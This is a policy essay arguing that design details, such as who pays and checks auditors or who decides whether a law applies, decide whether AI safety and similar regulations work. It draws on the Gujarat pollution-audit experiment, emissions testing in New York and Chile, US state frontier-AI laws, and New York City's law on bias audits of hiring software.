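# How design details reverse the effects of similar AI safety policies

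## How two versions of the same policy can have opposite effects

In 2013 Germany made petrol stations report every price change to a central database that feeds drivers' phone apps, and the stations' profit margins fell. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual concrete makers' prices in 1993, concrete became more expensive.

Both measures were mandatory price disclosure, a name that doesn't specify who will read the prices or what those readers can do with them. Economists have found a number of policies in markets, factories and schools where details like these determined whether the policy worked. Governments are now writing rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the names of these rules (independent audit, safety framework, incident report, threshold) leave just as much unspecified. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the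 legal research institute LawAI, US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the media called them all "AI legislation". Colorado's act on bias in automated decisions and California's act on catastrophic risk were both considered landmark AI laws, though they address entirely different problems.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and voluntary schemes. It finds broad agreement that developers should assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and publish a document on how they do so, but much less agreement on definitions and scope. Two laws with the same headings may therefore do quite different things.

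A *design parameter* is a choice within a policy that the policy's name doesn't specify, such as who pays the auditor or where a threshold lies. Every policy has dozens, and most probably matter little. A *decisive parameter* is one that, if changed, would turn the policy's effect from helpful to useless or harmful. A *reversal* is a stronger result, in which two versions of the same policy move the outcome in opposite directions. Suppose that audits cut pollution when a court pays the auditor but have no effect when the factory pays. Who pays is then a decisive parameter, but this is not a reversal, because neither version increases pollution.

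A policy that backfires is worse than no policy, because it does damage for as long as it is in force. One that merely fails wastes its budget and some time, but a legislature can repair it later without great loss. A study that finds no clear effect can't establish that two versions of a policy have opposite effects, since it may have been too small to detect any effect. Establishing that requires a measured benefit from one version and a measured harm from the other.

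People who propose AI policies have known about this danger for some time. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser warned in 2023 that there were many ways his own suggestions could be "net-negative", whether on further analysis or on implementation. He added that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out the design details of any of them well enough to implement it immediately.

### Net effect

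The simplest way to see how a sensible rule can do harm is to keep two totals. One is the harm avoided by those who comply. The other is the harm created by responses that the rule invites. The net effect is the first total minus the second:

net effect = (number who comply × harm each avoids) − (number who respond badly × harm each adds)

Suppose a hundred firms each cause 1 unit of harm a year, and a new rule requires them to change a practice. Sixty comply and each cuts its harm by 0.5 units, avoiding 30 units in total. The other forty switch to a practice the rule does not cover, and each causes 1 more unit, adding 40. Total harm rises from 100 units to 110. An inspector who visited only the sixty compliant firms would find that their harm had halved, and might well report a success.

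A second version of the rule differs only in that it also covers the substitute practice. If the forty then carry on as before, the rule still avoids 30 units of harm and creates none, so total harm falls to 70. The pair of rules is a reversal, and coverage is the decisive parameter. If instead nobody had complied or switched, harm would have stayed at 100 and the rule would merely have failed.

With these invented sizes, the tipping point is two-thirds compliance. If 66 firms comply and 34 switch, the rule avoids 33 units and creates 34. If 67 comply and 33 switch, it avoids 33.5 and creates 33, so one firm's decision reverses the net effect. The closer a policy is to its tipping point, the less clumsy drafting it takes to reverse its effect, and legislators seldom know in advance how close a policy is.

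The sum counts only harm, not the cost of compliance. It also treats all firms as alike, which is more accurate for petrol stations than for AI developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four of the five developers covered by a rule comply and each cut their harm by 0.5, while the fifth responds in a way that adds 3. Total harm rises by 1 despite 80 percent compliance. When one company could cause most of the harm, the compliance rate is a poor measure of whether a rule reduces it.

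Responses that create harm tend to arrive by one of a few routes:

- A company that picks and pays its own checker can obtain a clean report, and regulators or customers who trust the report then watch the company less closely.
- People whom a rule bars from one practice may take up a worse one that the rule leaves alone.
- Information that a government publishes for buyers may be more useful to sellers, who can use it to keep their prices in step.
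- When a rule gives a safety task to one party, another party that used to share the work may stop doing it.

The captive checker differs slightly from the other cases. A false report by itself only reduces the harm a policy prevents, towards zero, and it causes harm only when someone takes fewer precautions because of it. Bad audits therefore probably make a policy ineffective more often than they make it harmful, unless a regulator or the public relies heavily on the certificate.

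### How economists measure a policy's effect

A policy's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so economists estimate it in two main ways.

One method is random assignment, in which researchers draw lots among, say, several hundred factories to decide which half comes under the policy. Because chance decides, the two groups should be much alike in size, age and attitude to the law, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap in outcomes luck would produce. Any gap well beyond that is due to the policy. To test a design parameter, researchers can instead assign factories at random to two versions of the policy, which gives the clearest evidence available on whether a detail is decisive. The method needs a fair number of factories, because with only six, luck could account for almost any result.

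The other is to compare places that have the policy with similar places that lack it. Suppose harm falls from 100 to 90 in a region with a new rule, and from 100 to 85 in a neighbouring region without it (invented numbers again). The comparison suggests that the rule left harm 5 higher than it would otherwise have been, although a simple before-and-after reading would credit the rule with a fall of 10. This assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the rule. Economists usually check whether it did so in earlier years, which can make the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

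AI policy has almost no measurements of either kind, and the newness of the laws is only one reason. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which is too few for a lottery. Unaffected places to use for comparison are also scarce, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere and a rule in one state can change its conduct in all of them. LawAI observes that the California and New York laws are already starting to work as a de facto national standard, which leaves economists without a comparison group.

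The law's effect on catastrophes is also hard to measure. New York's statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. With luck, no such event will happen, and none would have happened without the law. Researchers would then have to count something easier to observe, such as reported incidents, but a reporting law changes the number of reports whether or not it changes the number of incidents. New York's reports will also be exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may not be able to count them.

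In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) address this problem by broadening what counts as evidence. They argue that medicine can prioritise randomised trials because it has stronger scientific foundations, but that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for this, so policymakers should also draw on history, case comparisons, simulation and adversarial testing. Their own cases come from the internet, consumer products and energy. This is a reasonable argument for learning from other industries, though it does not establish how well any particular lesson applies to AI. They also call for policies that generate evidence, and warn that early design choices are hard to undo because later technology and rules build on them. If that is right, a bad design choice made in 2026 could remain in place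 even after evidence shows it was wrong.

Others have used the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts how Newsom and several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, arguing that it addressed future risks nobody had yet observed. They wanted evidence that the harm exists, which is different from evidence that a given rule reduces it. Researchers can hardly measure a rule's effect until some version of the rule is in force.

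### The AI laws and their status in December 2026

Three US states have enacted laws on the most capable AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

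California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties if they don't. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the law took effect in January 2026, so it is the only one of the three state laws already in force.

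New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its duties are largely similar to those in California's law, but its deadline for incident reports is shorter. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with a new state office by that date. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

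Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. A law firm's briefing, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin only in 2028.

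The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI systems and includes duties for the makers of general-purpose models. A Code of Practice spells out those duties, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is the closest European counterpart to the state laws. CSIS judges that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's power to enforce them to begin in August 2026.

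The federal government has spent a year trying to override the state laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts up to 29 November. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The White House released a framework for legislation in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws.

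The Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging Colorado's law on automated decisions. Colorado's was the only state AI law that the executive order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

Congress could still limit or override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override them and give AI companies a duty of care. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its original text would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

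On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, before the full text of the revised bill was released. The summary calls instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way. Both versions are federal preemption, but if the federal standard turned out weak, the original wording would stop states from adding to it in those areas, while a floor would let them go further. Broadband Breakfast notes that a floor leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective".

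## Environmental audits in Gujarat: who picks, pays and checks the auditor

A *third-party audit* is a check of an organisation's conduct or reports by a body other than the organisation or the regulator. In most such markets the audited organisation chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as large AI developers in Illinois will from 2028. This gives the auditor a reason to please the client, who can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that tested what happens when a regulator removes that reason. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states.

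### The old system

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

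The scheme's rules already included licensing, rotation and penalties. Each audit team needed four members with degrees in relevant sciences, and the Board recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its licence, and its reports on other plants would become void. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. In practice, about three in ten plants submitted nothing in a given year, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them.

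Even with these safeguards, the auditor's customer was still the plant it audited. An audit firm that had to give up one plant after three years still needed other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helped it get hired. The threat of losing a licence was probably weak too, because nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements.

Many auditors seem to have charged too little to take all the readings they reported. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. A real audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost around 40,000.

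Everyone involved knew this. Board staff thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the Board did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. By random draw, 233 of them came under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

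- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out *backchecks*, unannounced repeats of an auditor's measurement by someone else, used to test the auditor. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a backcheck.
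- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also did backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules. These plants' auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

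### What the auditors reported

Under the old rules, auditors were making up much of what they reported. They reported that 7 percent of plants were above the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant dangerous to health, but 59 percent were above it in the backchecks. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings.

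The auditors probably picked numbers just below the limit so that plants would pass without attracting attention. Readings can also cluster there for innocent reasons, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply, but then the backchecks would have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, 56 percent of backcheck readings met the standard. The auditors' readings met it 29 percentage points more often, and Duflo and colleagues interpret this gap as the share of readings falsely reported as compliant. Under the new rules, the gap shrank to about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39 percent of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, while only 14 percent of backcheck readings fell there.

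Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old. Across all auditors, the difference was 15 points. Because the difference was no smaller within the same firm, more honest auditors volunteering for the new scheme can't explain it.

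The comparison also counts against two other explanations, that auditors became more honest because researchers were watching them or because they were earning more overall. Either would have affected a firm's reports at both kinds of plant. The plants differed in the terms on which the firm worked, so stricter licensing of auditors would probably have achieved little in Gujarat. However, when Duflo and colleagues measured the same firms' reports against the backchecks, for which they had far fewer readings, the improvement was somewhat smaller and they could not rule out chance.

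### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the other group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, and the spread in Gujarat was very wide. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

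Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The change in the share of readings that met the standard was also too small, because a plant at several times the legal limit can cut its pollution a lot and still be over it.

The Board's record of penalties probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution and the rest did not. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where they found it above ten times the limit. Mainly the worst polluters, therefore, had much to fear from an accurate report. If the Board had punished nobody, the same reform might have produced honest reports without reducing pollution.

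The average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction fell to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. They argue that the high readings were real, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

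The terms on which auditors worked were therefore decisive in Gujarat, but the experiment doesn't show that changing them reversed the audits' effect. Both groups of plants had to be audited, so we can't tell from it whether the old audits did a little good, no good or some harm compared with having none. Serious harm seems unlikely, because the Board didn't trust the reports.

### Which of the four changes mattered

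The experiment introduced the new rules together, and its sample was too small to test each change separately. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement a regulator would get by adopting, say, backchecks alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could pocket the money or pass it back to the plant. If the regulator added backchecks but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old prices, they could not afford to do a proper audit. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

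Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell gradually, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, then began to fall again. Auditors seem to have reported more truthfully once their pay depended on accuracy. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, and other things changed at the start of 2010, including which auditors were assigned to which plants. The jump is therefore only suggestive evidence, much weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

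The researchers also report what they call tentative evidence that backchecks work by themselves. At plants under the old rules, audit firms became more accurate when one of their clients had recently been backchecked, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

### Choice of tester in New York and Chile

Some governments license vehicle emissions testers and fix or cap the price of a test, but let drivers choose where to go. This helps isolate the effect of choice, which the Gujarat experiment changed along with how auditors were paid and checked.

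*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

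Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by a little under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. The researchers estimated that this meant about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect is small, and because nobody assigned stations to locations at random, places with many stations might differ in other ways.

Several details nevertheless suggest cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were close by. Competition raised pass rates for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer ones. It also had no detectable effect for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. Stations in their first year, which still had to attract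 customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

In 2010, New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations stayed lenient despite licences, fixed prices and some checking, which suggests that the plant's power to choose its auditor was an important part of the problem in Gujarat as well. But New York's drivers also paid the tester, so the study can't separate the effect of choosing the tester from the effect of paying.

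Vehicle emissions tests show the same pattern around legal limits as Gujarat's audits. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that the number of results drops abruptly at the limit. When the state it studied tightened its standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The small effect in New York may be misleading, because most drivers there already had many stations to choose from. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied Chile, where about half of the local markets have only one company. Between 2015 and 2024, the government let new companies into 13 of these markets. The researchers used licence plates to track cars at least ten years old, and compared each car's results at the same station before and after a competitor arrived.

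After a competitor arrived, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90 to about 95 percent, roughly halving the failure rate. Air monitors in those markets recorded about 20 percent more pollution. The effect was strongest where the existing company had been a monopoly, and further competitors seemed to add little. The researchers also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations.

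Supervision in Chile was fairly strict. State inspectors made unannounced visits every week and rotated between stations, and the stations could not do repairs or sell parts. But the inspectors mainly checked the machines and the premises, and only sometimes followed a car through its test. Gujarat's backchecks tested more directly whether the reported numbers were true. The size of the Chilean effect is also uncertain, since the estimates become smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's long-run trend.

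Barahona and colleagues also roughly compare Santiago's emissions tests with having no tests, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. They calculate that, compared with having a single testing company, vehicle emissions are 31 percent higher with competing companies and would be 56 percent higher if the city abolished the tests. On these figures, competition removes more than half of the tests' possible benefit, but the tests still reduce emissions, so this is not a reversal either. The estimate assumes that cars that fail get lasting repairs. The Chilean data support that assumption, but Sanders and Sandler found in California that repairs after a failed test had no measurable effect on air pollution.

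The researchers propose that governments award each market to a single company through a competitive tender. Alternatively, a government could assign drivers to stations and let them switch by trading permits or paying a tax. Either approach would make it harder for drivers to shop around for a lenient tester. In the abstract of their April 2026 version, the researchers describe a single company as the only solution. In the abstract of the later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, they claim only that it is effective in reducing pass rates.

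### More inspections in Gujarat

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on visits by the Board's own inspectors. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and had the extra inspections assigned at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The extra inspections probably did little because they went to the wrong plants, finding fewer extreme violators than the inspections the Board targeted itself. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. The researchers used a model based partly on the experimental results to estimate that inspections targeted by the Board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes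 from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra inspections did little.

Random assignment was part of the successful package for audits, but it made inspections less effective. In the audit experiment, the plants already had to be audited, and random assignment determined only who audited them. This broke the commercial tie between plant and auditor without leaving any plant less closely watched. In the inspection experiment, the extra inspections were assigned to plants at random, which made no use of what the Board knew about who was polluting.

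The quality of checks seems to have mattered more than their frequency. Doubling inspections achieved little, whereas pollution fell under the new audit rules even though auditors still made three visits a year. But Duflo and colleagues also conclude that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Truthful audits could supply some of that information, so extra inspections and the new audit rules may work best together.

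### Adoption in India

The Board changed its audit rules in response to the first experiment. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat's rules of January 2015 provide for random assignment of auditors and checks on the accuracy of their work. In describing the new rules, 3ie does not mention payment from a central pool or pay tied to accuracy. If the state left these out, the reform may not produce the same results as the experiment, because plants that still pay their auditors directly can more easily reward a favourable report.

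India's national government has since introduced its own scheme, the Environment Audit Rules, which came into force on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules include registration of auditors, a code of conduct and provisions for random assignment. A legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

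The experiment lasted two years, too short to show whether the effects would persist in a permanent scheme. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

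## New York City's audits of hiring software: who decides that the law applies

Some of Gujarat's plants skipped their audits by claiming that the rule did not apply to them. New York City has a law requiring audits of hiring software. Most of the employers that researchers checked had published nothing under it, and outsiders can't tell how many of them were breaking the law.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, although the employer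 need not offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

The law bars auditors who worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The law also sets no standard for the tool to meet, so an employer whose audit reveals severe bias can keep using the tool if it publishes the result.

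### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often candidates from different groups get through:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If three more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.8.

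The 0.8 figure comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

For tools that only score candidates, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median of all applicants, and compares those shares. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise this method because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

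Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Some of these groups are so small that one person can change the ratio noticeably. In an example in the city's rules, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.79; if one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This makes statistical sense, but it means audits often contain no ratios for Indigenous applicants.

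### How an employer can conclude that its tool is exempt

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's 2023 rules define this phrase and several others, and an employer can apply them in four steps:

1. Does the software make a prediction or classification, using inputs or weights that a computer at least partly chose? If a manager set all the weights by hand, the law does not apply. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, note that this exempts even weights that someone chose in order to discriminate.
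2. Does it produce a score, ranking, label or recommendation? Software that only transcribes interviews is exempt.
3. Does the employer use it to decide whether someone who has applied for a specific job, or is up for promotion, should advance? Software that finds promising people who have not applied is outside the definition.
4. Does the employer rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions? If it does none of these, the tool is exempt.

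The last step gives employers the most discretion. Suppose a company combines a tool's score with a recruiter's rating and a written test, weighted 40, 30 and 30 percent. The score outweighs each of the others, so the company needs an audit. If the company changes the weights to a third each, the score no longer outweighs the other two. As long as the score never overrules them, the company can conclude that it is exempt, even though it still uses the same software on the same applicants. It could even adopt equal weights officially while its recruiters kept following the score.

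However, a company that rejects low scorers before anyone reads their applications is relying on the score alone at that stage. In an example from the department's rules, software that screens CVs early in the process needs an audit even though people make the final decision.

Nobody has to approve an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover its hiring software. The employer does not have to register the tool, file its reasons or tell applicants, so the same product may need an audit at one company but not at another. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

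### The search for audits

Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Null Compliance* how many employers were complying a few months after enforcement began. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers found in an earlier search for published audits. Removing companies far from New York left 511 employers, and the researchers drew 391 of them at random. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

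Only 18 (5 percent) of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice. Eleven had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These rates are approximate. The sample included employers already known to have published audits, which probably raised the audit rate. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

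The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it chose not to publish. It might have notified candidates by email or post, or put the documents where the students could not find them. Only some of these are violations. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

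Anywhere from zero to 95 percent of the employers that had to publish an audit may have failed to do so, depending on how many of the 373 without a published audit needed one. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The replies don't show how many of the 23 were right.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. By November 2024, they had collected 116 audits in 44 reports and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool is in use, but they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

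The audits were often weak. Some that used test data instead of data from real applicants took their scores from a random number generator, so they could not show how the tool treats people. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

### Why publishing a poor ratio is risky

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives potential opponents the calculation they would use in a discrimination case. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would normally see such figures only when pursuing a complaint. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish an audit under a local law. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a lawsuit.

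The city's fines are small by comparison. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost at most $547,500. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a poor ratio raises the chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit by 2 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is then $40,000, so staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine is above about 7 percent. An employer could avoid both risks by giving up the tool, but it would lose any savings from using it.

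Wright and colleagues described this risk in 2024, and the federal part of it depends on how actively the EEOC pursues such cases. Private lawsuits are a risk in any case, and some states have added to it. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated AI use that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions as a civil rights violation, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

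There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8, but auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have a ratio that low.

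Gerchick and colleagues' later sample looks much worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low and these were scattered at random, about 42 percent of full audits would contain at least one. Neither figure measures how many bad audits employers have kept private.

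### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations involved the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results.

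Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies were already known to have published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department checked published audits poorly, but it does not measure how many companies wrongly considered themselves exempt.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This works poorly for this law because an applicant who gets no notice usually has no way of knowing that software scored the application. Applicants who wanted to complain also had trouble reaching the department. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never got through to the right agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

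In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints. She said the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The department could get technical help from another city office but rarely did.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints and reviews audits, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

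Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, say that it does. The law's text does not require a complaint before enforcement.

The department became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But in August, the Washington Legal Foundation's paper described enforcement of the hiring law as quiet. More inspectors would improve coverage only if they examined companies that had published nothing and checked how those companies used their hiring tools' scores.

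### The case for the law and its narrow definition

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so the department had no model to copy. Mayuga described the bias audit as a new and undefined concept when the law passed. The law created a market for these audits and made some information about hiring tools public.

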